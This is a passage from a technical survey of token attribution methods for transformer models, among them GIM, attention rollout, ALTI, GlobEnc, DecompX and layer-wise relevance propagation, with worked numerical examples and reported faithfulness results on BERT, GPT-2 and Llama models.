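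- **Products.** Where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, GIM halves the gradient. Suppose the input is 3 and the query and key are 4 and 5 times the input, which makes them 12 and 15. Their product is 180, so setting the input to zero removes 180. The ordinary gradient estimate is $3\times(4\times15+12\times5)=360$, which counts the effect twice.

A token's GIM score is the dot product of this altered gradient with the difference between the token's embedding and a whitespace token's, which makes GIM a signed variant of Input×Gradient.

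Tests of GIM covered seven language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and six datasets, including BoolQ, FEVER, HateXplain and movie reviews. These datasets include human rationales, but the tests measured only faithfulness, through comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so they don't show whether GIM's top-scored tokens are the ones people marked.

The gains in faithfulness were large. For movie reviews and the smallest LLaMA model, comprehensiveness was 0.71 with GIM, 0.34 with Input×Gradient, 0.31 with DeepLIFT and 0.28 with Integrated Gradients. Little of this gain came from the softmax change, which corrects for self-repair. Comprehensiveness was 0.68 without that change, 0.63 without the layer normalization change and 0.62 without the halving of products. On BoolQ, the same three removals lowered it from 0.69 to 0.68, 0.36 and 0.45 respectively. The softmax change mattered more in some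 other cases, such as HateXplain with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where removing it lowered comprehensiveness from 0.63 to 0.50. The researchers found self-repair in every input they examined, so a fault in the gradient can evidently be common without having much effect on the ranking of tokens.

The same experiments show that Integrated Gradients can be fragile. Its comprehensiveness was between 0.46 and 0.67 on all six datasets for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but at most 0.03 on five of them for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Too few steps or an unsuitable baseline could explain the drop, and the completeness check would show whether there were too few steps.

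### Attention weights and attention rollout

The simplest attention score for BERT is the weight from the CLS position to position $i$ in the final layer, averaged over the $H$ heads:

$$s_i=\frac1H\sum_h a^h_{\text{CLS},i}$$

These scores are the same for every label, since the labels enter only at the classification head. The medical coding model that Edin and colleagues used in 2024 has an extra attention layer at the end, with a learned query vector for each code, so every code has its own weights. Multiplying a weight by its gradient is another way to make the score depend on the label:

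$$s_i=a_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\right|$$

The absolute value removes the sign, so a token that counts against the label can still score high.

Final-layer weights connect the output to positions in the layer below, which already contain information from the whole text. Attention rollout traces the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average each layer's attention matrix over its heads to get $\bar A^{(l)}$, mix it with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results:

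$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

The CLS row of $R$ contains the scores. For example, a network might have two layers and three positions (CLS, "superb" and "story"). In the second layer, CLS puts a weight of 0.8 on "story" and 0.2 on "superb", so the final-layer scores favor "story". In the first layer, "story" puts all its weight on "superb", and the other two positions put all theirs on themselves. After mixing with the identity matrix, the second-layer weights for CLS are 0.5 on itself, 0.4 on "story" and 0.1 on "superb". Mixing also splits the first-layer weight of "story" evenly between itself and "superb", so half of the 0.4 goes to "superb". Rollout therefore gives "superb" $0.1+0.2=0.3$ and "story" 0.2, which reverses the ranking.

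Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared each token's score with the effect of replacing that token with an unknown-word symbol. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for final-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. When they compared the scores with gradients instead, the gap was smaller, with correlations of 0.46 for attention and 0.54 for rollout. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, both methods correlated only weakly with gradients, at 0.09 and 0.13. Rollout's success on verbs therefore doesn't seem to carry over to the kind of classifier that most research on human rationales uses.

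Rollout greatly simplifies the model by assuming that the residual connection always supplies half of the result and by leaving out the feed-forward networks and the value vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as describing propagation through the attention weights, not how the hidden vectors evolve. Rollout scores are never negative, and they don't depend on the label, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. The 2024 coding study made them depend on the code by multiplying them by the code's attention weights, but rollout still performed poorly.

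### What the weights leave out

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of vectors, so a large weight on a short vector can contribute little. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured attention weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Separators, commas and full stops had large weights but short vectors, so their contributions were generally small. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but weights were almost unrelated to rarity (0.06). BERT apparently reduces the influence of common words through their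 vectors. Attention scores leave out vector length, so they can overrate punctuation and function words, which people rarely mark as evidence.

The second fault is that the vector at each position mixes in content from other tokens. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each vector inside BERT. A token's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed the most at 30% of positions. Yet a simple linear transformation of the final vectors identified the original token 93% of the time. A vector can evidently preserve its token's identity while most of its content comes from other tokens, so a large weight on the final "story" position doesn't mean that "story" was the evidence.

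Either fault could explain why attention in the coding model often gave high scores to tokens without letters or digits, such as commas. If a comma's value vector is short, the model barely uses that position and the high score is wrong. The other explanation, which Edin and colleagues suggest, is that the network stores information about the surrounding text at such positions. The model would then depend on the comma's position, but the evidence would have come from other words. Training doesn't determine where the network stores this information, which may be why attention scores varied so much between training runs of the same model.

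In long texts, attention weights are also not unique. Each head in base BERT works with vectors of 64 numbers, and Brunner and colleagues prove that once a text has more than 65 tokens, infinitely many sets of valid weights give a head the same output. At 512 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 447 independent directions without changing the output. When the researchers removed the part of the weights that has no effect, the large weights on separators in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' findings. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) replies that the proof neglects how the weights arise. They are computed from queries and keys, which are also limited in size, and this restricts the weights the network can produce.

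### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had argued about whether attention explains predictions before most of these faults were known. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if it does, attention weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested mainly recurrent networks with a single attention layer, and neither condition held consistently. On IMDB film reviews, attention weights had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of deleting each word. In one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

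*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, points out that Jain and Wallace constructed the alternative weights separately for each text, which doesn't show that a trained model would ever produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave such weights to a simple diagnostic network, it performed worse than with the original weights, which suggests that the original weights contain useful information. The correlation test is also weak. Gradients and deletion fail on redundant words, so a low correlation could result from flaws in either attention or the measures it is compared with. Jain and Wallace warn that these measures are insufficient for interpreting a network.

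Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran experiments with people, using only tasks where attention correlates with other measures of importance. They concluded that even for these tasks, attention was not suitable for increasing people's trust in a model or reliance on it.

The dispute was about whether attention is faithful, and the recurrent networks at its center didn't have twelve layers of mixing. For transformers, the missing value vectors and the mixed positions are stronger objections than the existence of alternative weights. Some newer methods try to repair attention with gradients. AttInGrad, for example, multiplies the final-layer weight by the Input×Gradient score. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, designed for text-generating models, includes the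 value vectors as well. In each layer, it scores position $i$ as

$$H_i=\text{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is a softened attention weight, $v_i$ is the value vector and $w_c$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to entry $c$ of the attention output. A large weight on a short vector now counts for little, and so does a long vector that points in a direction the logit doesn't depend on. In tests on Llama and Mistral models, Grad-ELLM did well on a version of comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. It also combines the scores from several layers by position, so the score of a deep "story" position still goes entirely to "story", even if most of that vector came from "superb".

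## How does ALTI trace a prediction back to its input tokens?

In each layer, ALTI splits the attention block's output at every position into one part per incoming position and turns the parts into shares. It then multiplies the shares of successive layers to give each input token a score. Unlike attention scores, this method accounts for the length of the vectors that a head adds up, and it doesn't treat the vector at each position in deeper layers as if it belonged to a single token.

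### Splitting the attention block

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, showed how to split the attention block's output at position $i$ into parts, one from each position. The heads' output is a sum over positions, and the residual connection adds the block's input vector at position $i$. Layer normalization can also be split. It subtracts the mean, and the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means. It then divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole sum, but this number is the same for every part. For example, the parts (4, 0) and (0, 2) add up to (4, 2), which has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalization gives (1, −1). Subtracting each part's own mean and dividing by the same standard deviation gives (2, −2) and (−1, 1), which also add up to (1, −1).

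The output $z_i$ of the attention block is therefore

$$z_i=\sum_j T_i(x_j)+b_i,\qquad T_i(x_j)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\Big(\sum_h a^h_{ij}\,x_jW^h_VW^h_O+[j=i]\,x_i\Big)L$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation, $L$ is a matrix that subtracts the mean and applies the learned scale, and $[j=i]$ is 1 for the position's own vector and 0 for all others. The term $b_i$ contains learned constants that don't come from any token.

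This sum reproduces the block's output exactly. However, it treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, although both depend on the text. A token therefore gets no credit for making a head attend to another position.

Kobayashi and colleagues used the lengths of the parts to estimate how much of each output comes from other positions. On Wikipedia passages, the average was 19% for BERT and 16% for RoBERTa. Attention rollout gives 49% for BERT because it assumes that the residual connection supplies half of the result. The residual connection carries much longer vectors than the heads produce, so rollout gives too much credit to other tokens at each layer. No other fixed share would work well either, since the measured share in BERT ranged from 1% to 61%.

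### GlobEnc and the length of each part

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) measures each part's contribution by its length, the L2 norm. It puts these lengths into matrices and multiplies the matrices across layers, as rollout does with attention weights. It also includes the layer normalization that follows the feed-forward network, but leaves out the network itself because it contains a non-linear function that doesn't split into a sum. The network still affects the standard deviation in that normalization.

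The tests on BERT measured rank correlation with Input×Gradient scores. On SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, attention rollout had a correlation of −0.24. Using vector lengths in place of attention weights, without the residual connection, gave 0.44, and including the residual connection raised this to 0.73. Adding the attention block's layer normalization lowered the correlation to −0.21, and also adding the normalization after the feed-forward network raised it to 0.77.

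The drop is surprising, because the version with one normalization describes the attention block more completely. Modarressi and colleagues found that each normalization has extreme learned scales in a few dimensions, and that the scales of the two tend to be opposites. They suspect that the effects partly cancel when both are included. Input×Gradient has its own faults, so a high correlation with it doesn't show that GlobEnc is faithful. Their other datasets included HateXplain, but there too they compared GlobEnc only with gradients, not with the human rationales.

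### From length to distance

ALTI starts from the same parts that produced the correlation of −0.21, but doesn't measure them by their L2 norm. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* gives two reasons for this. First, the L2 norm measures a part's length but not its direction. The outputs of an attention block all point in similar directions, while the parts point in many different ones, especially in early layers, so a long part may contribute little to the direction of the output. Second, a few dimensions have extremely large values, and the L2 norm squares every entry, so an entry of 10 counts a hundred times as much as an entry of 1.

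ALTI instead measures how close each part is to the whole output, using the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries:

$$d_{ij}=\lVert z_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1,\qquad c_{ij}=\frac{\max(0,\;\lVert z_i\rVert_1-d_{ij})}{\sum_k\max(0,\;\lVert z_i\rVert_1-d_{ik})}$$

A part equal to the output has a distance of zero and gets the largest possible value before the division. A part consisting only of zeros gets a value of zero, as does any part farther from the output. The division makes the shares at each position sum to 1.

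Two small cases show how this works. Each has two tokens, A and B, vectors with two entries, and no constants.

| | Case 1: A | Case 1: B | Case 2: A | Case 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Output | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| L1 norm of the output | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Distance from the output | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Norm minus distance | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
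| ALTI share | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Share by L2 norm | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

In case 1, the two measures agree. In case 2, B changes the output from (3, 0) to (2, 1), yet its ALTI share is zero. B gains credit for the second entry, where it has the same sign as the output, and loses the same amount for the first entry, where it has the opposite sign. If the classification head used only the second entry, B would be the entire reason for the prediction. ALTI's formula doesn't account for which entries matter later, so a token that decides the label can get no credit.

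### Multiplying through the layers

The shares for one layer form a matrix $C^{(l)}$, with a row for each position after the block and a column for each position before it. As in attention rollout, the product of the matrices traces the final vectors back to the input:

$$R=C^{(L)}\cdots C^{(2)}C^{(1)}$$

For a BERT classifier, the CLS row of $R$ again contains the token scores.

Suppose a network has two layers and three positions: CLS, "superb" and "story". In the second layer, CLS takes 0.7 of its vector from itself, 0.25 from "story" and 0.05 from "superb". In the first layer, "story" takes 0.8 from itself and 0.2 from "superb", and the other two positions take everything from themselves. "Superb" then scores $0.05+0.25\times0.2=0.10$, "story" scores $0.25\times0.8=0.20$, and CLS keeps 0.70. If "story" had taken half of its vector from "superb", as it might under rollout's fixed assumption,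 "superb" would have scored 0.175 and "story" 0.125. The ranking of tokens can therefore depend on how well the method estimates the residual connection.

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) extends ALTI to translation models, in which one transformer processes the source text and another generates the translation.

### What the scores leave out

ALTI omits the feed-forward networks. They don't move information between positions, but they can strengthen or erase what a vector contains. If the network at "story" removed everything that came from "superb", ALTI would still pass on the 0.2. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) later extended the analysis of vector lengths to feed-forward networks. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) applies ALTI's formula to them in large language models by treating a feed-forward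 network's output as one more term in a sum.

ALTI also leaves out the classification head, so its scores are the same for every label, as they are for attention weights and rollout. A high score means that much of the CLS vector came from that token, whether or not the chosen label depends on what the token contributed.

The scores also have no sign, so "overlong" could score as high as "superb" in a positive review.

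In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) add the objection they consider most important, that ALTI reduces each part to a single number before going on to the next layer and so discards the part's direction. In the example above, 20% of the "story" vector came from "superb". If the next layer's value matrix passed on only the "superb" portion, ALTI would still give "story" 80% of the credit and "superb" 20%.

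### The original experiments

The ALTI paper tests the method on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, using four datasets. Three are for sentiment classification: SST-2, IMDB (longer film reviews) and Yelp (business reviews). In the fourth, the model predicts whether a masked verb in a Wikipedia sentence is singular or plural. The paper compares ALTI with other methods, including plain gradients, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients (100 steps, with mask tokens as the baseline text), attention rollout and GlobEnc.

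All the accuracy results come from masking tests, with cutoffs of up to 50% of the tokens. The table gives the results for BERT, with comprehensiveness first (higher is better) and sufficiency second (lower is better).

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.204 / 0.076 | 0.192 / 0.052 | 0.083 / 0.101 | 0.284 / 0.145 |
| Input×Gradient (mean) | 0.207 / 0.073 | 0.213 / 0.054 | 0.087 / 0.098 | 0.285 / 0.145 |
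| Integrated Gradients (L2 norm) | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| Attention rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

ALTI did best on both measures for all three models on all four datasets, except for one tie on sufficiency with a version of Integrated Gradients.

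Most of the gain came from replacing length with distance. Using the L2 norm of each part and multiplying the matrices as usual gave a comprehensiveness of 0.134 for BERT on SST-2. Using the L2 distance from the output raised it to 0.300, and the L1 distance raised it to 0.317. Choosing L1 over L2 mattered more for RoBERTa on IMDB, where the same three versions scored 0.133, 0.203 and 0.266. Adding the second layer normalization to ALTI made almost no difference on SST-2. GlobEnc probably depends on this normalization mainly because lengths are so sensitive to a few extreme dimensions.

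The researchers also applied each method to ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. ALTI's rankings varied less across the models than those of the gradient methods. This stability is useful if the models reach their predictions in the same way, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that always ranked the longest words highest would also be perfectly stable.

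According to the paper, gradient methods become less accurate on longer texts while ALTI does not. This claim rests on a few highlighted reviews. In one negative Yelp review, for instance, ALTI gave high scores to "depressing" and "don't plan on returning", which the gradient methods tended to miss. The masking results support the claim only in part. The table below shows how far ALTI's comprehensiveness exceeded that of the best gradient method for each model.

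| Model | SST-2 (short) | IMDB (long) | Yelp (long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42% | 44% | 130% |
| RoBERTa | 16% | 18% | 35% |
| DistilBERT | 13% | 8% | 85% |

ALTI's lead was about the same on SST-2 and IMDB but much larger on Yelp. According to the paper, IMDB and Yelp reviews are similar in length, so something other than length must explain much of the difference. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so even the longest of these reviews is short compared with a hospital record.

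The original masking tests are evidence that ALTI is faithful, but none of the experiments measures its plausibility by comparing its scores with human rationales. The highlighted phrases look like ones an annotator would mark, but there are too few examples to tell how often this happens.

ALTI's success with small classifiers may not carry over to large language models. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran masking tests on Llama-3.1-8B that included *Information Flow Routes*, which uses ALTI's formula but not the whole method. They took the probability when only the top tokens were kept and subtracted the probability when those tokens were removed, so a higher result is better. *Information Flow Routes* did worse than random scores on factual sentences (−4.3 against 8.6) and on IMDB (−0.5 against 1.5). It did better only on questions about a given passage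 (12.4 against 1.8).

### ALTI-Logit

In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) connect ALTI's shares to an output score. Their method, ALTI-Logit, applies to text-generating models such as GPT-2, which normalize a vector before each block rather than after the addition. The final vector is then the sum of the embedding and the output of every block. The model multiplies this vector by a learned vector $u_w$ to get the logit of the next word $w$, so the logit is also a sum.

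Each attention block's contribution to the logit splits into amounts from individual positions. For the last position $t$, position $j$ contributes $T^{(l)}_t(x_j)\,u_w$ in layer $l$, where $x_j$ is the vector entering that layer and $T$ is the split adapted to this type of model. ALTI's shares then divide the amount among the input tokens. If $m^{(l-1)}_{jk}$ is the share of token $k$ in the vector at position $j$ before layer $l$, the token's score is

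$$s_k=\sum_l\sum_j m^{(l-1)}_{jk}\;T^{(l)}_t(x_j)\,u_w$$

In the researchers' example, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the second, so its score is $10\times\tfrac12+4\times\tfrac14=6$.

The scores now depend on the predicted word and can be negative. But the shares are still unsigned, so when a position raises the logit, every token mixed into it gets positive credit. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that ALTI-Logit records how much each feed-forward network adds to the logit but doesn't trace this amount back to the tokens. The token scores alone therefore don't add up to the logit.

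Arras and colleagues extended ALTI-Logit to Llama models but not to BERT, because BERT normalizes after each addition, which would have required substantially redesigning the method. ALTI-Logit therefore can't readily replace ALTI in the BERT classifiers that most research on human rationales uses.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on grammar. In "A report about the Impressionists has", for example, the evidence for "has" over "have" is "report". They identified the evidence with rules and a parser, so these are not human rationales, although grammar gives a clearer answer than most classification tasks do. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first evidence token. On one set of sentences, where the subject was about 16 tokens before the verb on average, ALTI-Logit scored 0.57 for GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.45 for a version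 without ALTI's shares, 0.43 for plain gradients and 0.25 for random scores. When the evidence was the word immediately before the prediction, the version without the shares scored higher, 0.74 to 0.65. The shares seem to help most when the evidence is further from the prediction.

According to Arras and colleagues, some of these results contain an error because the test of subject–verb agreement counted the first subject in the sentence as evidence, even if it belonged to another verb. On their own dataset, which marks the correct subjects, ALTI-Logit scored 0.81 on GPT-2 Small, compared with about 0.60 in the earlier test. It was the best of five methods on both GPT-2 models they tested. On the smaller of two Llama 3 models, it scored 0.62, while AttnLRP, a method that passes the logit backward through every layer, scored 0.81. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why the ranking changed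 between two such similar types of model.

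## How does DecompX split the output score among tokens, and how does it compare with relevance propagation?

DecompX splits every vector in the network into one part per input token and carries these parts through to the logit. Unlike ALTI, it keeps each part as a whole vector, so later layers can strengthen, weaken or erase each token's part separately. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the logit to the tokens, but it relies on nearly the same simplifications as DecompX and can give the same scores.

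### One vector for every pair of tokens

For a text of $N$ tokens, DecompX writes the vector at position $i$ as

$$x_i=\sum_{k=1}^{N}x_{i\leftarrow k}$$

where $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ is the part that came from input token $k$. Before the first layer, each position contains only its own token, so all the other parts are zero. After that, the twelve-token example review needs 144 vectors of 768 numbers in every layer.

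The attention block mixes the parts with the same weights as the full vectors:

$$z_{i\leftarrow k}=\sum_h\sum_j a^h_{ij}\,x_{j\leftarrow k}\,W^h_VW^h_O$$

Suppose the vector at "story" is (8, 2), with (8, 0) from "story" itself and (0, 2) from "superb". If a head in the next layer uses only the second entry, the part from "story" becomes zero. DecompX then gives "superb" all the credit for the head's output, while ALTI would give it 20%.

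The block also adds a bias, a learned constant $b$ that belongs to no token. Modarressi and colleagues divide it among the tokens by a rule they call AbsDot, in which token $k$ receives the share

$$\omega_k=\frac{|b\cdot z_{i\leftarrow k}|}{\sum_m|b\cdot z_{i\leftarrow m}|}$$

For example, if the parts are (3, 0) and (0, 1) and the bias is (1, 2), the dot products are 3 and 2. The first token gets 60% of the bias and the second gets 40%, so the parts become (3.6, 1.2) and (0.4, 1.8). Because the rule uses absolute values, long parts get large shares whether they point in the bias's direction or the opposite one. The researchers chose the rule partly because it worked well in preliminary tests, and they acknowledge that others are possible.

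The residual connection then adds each token's old part to its new one. DecompX handles layer normalization as ALTI does, except that it also divides the constant added by normalization among the tokens, using the same rule as for the other biases.

### A straight line in place of the activation function

The feed-forward network is harder to split because of its non-linear function, which in BERT is GELU:

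$$g(u)=u\,\Phi(u)$$

Here $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. If one unit in the network receives 3 from one token and −1 from another, its output is $g(2)=1.95$. Applying GELU to each part separately would give a total of $g(3)+g(-1)=2.84$ instead.

DecompX instead draws a straight line from the origin to the point the unit reached, $(u, g(u))$, and multiplies every part by the line's slope, $g(u)/u$.

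| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts before GELU | 3 and −1 | 3 and −5 |
| Sum | 2 | −2 |
| GELU of the sum | 1.95 | −0.05 |
| Slope | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| Parts after GELU | 2.93 and −0.98 | 0.07 and −0.11 |

The parts add up to the correct output in both cases, but the division in case 2 is questionable. Without the second token, the unit would have output 3.00, so that token lowered the output by 3.04, yet its score is only −0.11. Shapley values would be 1.48 for the first token and −1.52 for the second. So if "good" activates a unit and "not" switches it off, DecompX may give both words almost no credit at that unit, even though their interaction determined its output.

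The straight-line approximation relies on the function passing through the origin and never falling as its input rises. GELU falls slightly for some negative inputs, but the researchers ignore this because the values are small. They also considered using a different slope for each part, which might be more accurate but would need more justification.

### From the last layer to the logit

After the last layer, DecompX sends the parts of the CLS vector through the classification head. The head contains another non-linear function, which DecompX also replaces with a straight line. The result is one number per token for each label $c$, and these numbers add up to the logit:

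$$y_c=\sum_{k=1}^{N}y_{c\leftarrow k}$$

CLS and the separator also receive scores, so the words alone usually don't add up to the logit.

DecompX's scores have a sign and depend on the label, unlike ALTI's. In one example from Modarressi and colleagues, the classifier predicted that the second sentence followed from the first. ALTI and GlobEnc gave high scores to the words "or bolted", but DecompX linked them to a different label, contradiction.

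Adding up to the logit doesn't make DecompX's scores correct, since giving every token an equal share of the logit would meet the same condition. DecompX also treats the attention weights as fixed, so, like ALTI, it doesn't count a token's role in making a head attend to another position.

### The 2023 experiments

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT classifiers for four tasks: sentiment (SST-2), natural language inference (MNLI), question answering (QNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). Their main measure was AOPC, a version of comprehensiveness that replaces the top-scored tokens with mask tokens and averages the fall in probability over different masked shares of the text.

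| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX also did best when the researchers masked the lowest-scored tokens instead. On SST-2, the classifier was 92.9% accurate on full sentences, and its accuracy fell by 2.6 points when it received only the 10% of tokens that DecompX scored highest. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points with the next best decomposition method and by 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

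The comparison probably exaggerates DecompX's lead over gradient methods. The researchers scored tokens for these methods by the L2 norm, which removes the sign, so masking a top-scored word can raise the probability. They also ran Integrated Gradients with a step size of 0.1, which gives about ten points along the path, while Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300.

A score of 0.627 is hard to interpret alone, because the highest possible AOPC depends on the model. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two linear models of four inputs, for which the correct attributions are known. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When every input equals 1, perfect attributions get a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second depends mostly on one input.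 On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues found that rescaling the scores to each model's limits rarely changed the ranking of methods within one model, so DecompX's lead over ALTI on the same BERT classifier isn't an artifact of these limits. DecompX was also the best of the eight methods they tested, which included LIME, KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT but not ALTI. Its rescaled comprehensiveness on longer Yelp reviews was 0.75 for a BERT model trained on film reviews, but only 0.44 for a similarly trained RoBERTa. Every method did worse on this RoBERTa model. The researchers suspect that the model combines words in ways that violate the methods' assumptions, but they didn't test this.

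HateXplain includes human rationales, but Modarressi and colleagues used it only for masking tests. Their experiments are therefore evidence of faithfulness and don't measure plausibility.

### What the ablations show

The researchers also removed one component at a time from DecompX. The last row of the table shows GlobEnc with feed-forward networks added, which still reduces each part to a single number after every layer.

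| Version | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Without the classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |

Including biases made little difference to the ranking of tokens. Modarressi and colleagues include them mainly so that the scores add up to the logit and have meaningful signs. Without the biases, separator tokens also tended to get disproportionately large scores.

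Removing the head had the largest effect, lowering AOPC on SST-2 from 0.627 to 0.288. But it also changed how tokens were scored. Without logits, the researchers had to use the L2 norm of each token's part of the CLS vector, which loses both the sign of the contribution and the label it applies to. ALTI has no head either, yet it scored 0.416 on SST-2. ALTI's ablations showed that L2 norms do much worse than distances, so the norm may account for some of the fall. Scoring DecompX's final vectors with ALTI's distance would help separate the effect of the norm from that of removing the head.

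The table also complicates the main argument for DecompX, which is that reducing vectors to numbers between layers loses information. According to Modarressi and colleagues, DecompX without the head differs from GlobEnc with feed-forward networks only in carrying the vectors forward. It did better than GlobEnc on three datasets but worse on SST-2 (0.288 against 0.326). On that dataset, carrying the vectors forward apparently helped only by allowing DecompX to include the head.

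The head seems to matter much less for agreement with people. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) compared DecompX with human rationales on SST-2, using a RoBERTa-based model built for long texts. The score was the area under a curve, which reflects how often a marked token outranks an unmarked one, with 50 being chance. DecompX scored 58.5 with the head and 57.5 without it.

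### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Researchers originally designed LRP to find the pixels that contributed to an image classifier's output. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to measure the importance of attention heads rather than input tokens.

LRP starts with the logit and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's amount among the units below that, until it reaches the input. The amounts are called relevance, and the total should stay the same from layer to layer, a property known as conservation. If unit $j$ computes $z_j=\sum_i x_iw_{ij}+b_j$ and has relevance $R_j$, the unit below it with value $x_i$ receives

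$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

Implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An activation function has one input and one output, so LRP passes all of the output's relevance to the input.

In case 1 from the GELU table, the unit received 3 and −1 and put out 1.95. If that output goes straight into the logit, its relevance is 1.95. Relevance propagation passes this amount through the activation function unchanged, then divides it between the two tokens in the proportions 3/2 and −1/2. The tokens therefore get 2.93 and −0.98, as in DecompX.

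This is no coincidence. If the attention weights, standard deviations and activation slopes are fixed at their values for one text, the rest of the network is linear in its input vectors. The logit is then

$$f=c+\sum_k x_k\cdot g_k$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of this fixed network with respect to token $k$'s input vector and $c$ contains the effects of the biases. DecompX without biases sends each $x_k$ forward separately and ends with $x_k\cdot g_k$. LRP can compute all the $g_k$ in one backward pass and then multiply each by $x_k$. The scores are the same if both methods fix the same quantities and start from the same input vectors. Full DecompX also divides $c$ among the tokens, while LRP leaves it with the biases.

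Removing biases barely changed DecompX's masking results, so LRP should do about as well as DecompX on the same BERT classifiers. LRP would also avoid keeping a separate vector for every pair of tokens, which matters on long inputs.

### Why ordinary gradients don't conserve relevance

The formula above looks like Input×Gradient, which *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows to be a form of relevance propagation. In an ordinary transformer, however, Input×Gradient breaks conservation in two places.

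The more severe break is in layer normalization. Halving every entry of a vector halves its standard deviation too, so the normalized vector hardly changes. A linear estimate therefore predicts that removing the whole vector would have almost no effect. For a vector with variance $v$, the share of relevance that gets through is

$$1-\frac{v}{v+\epsilon}$$

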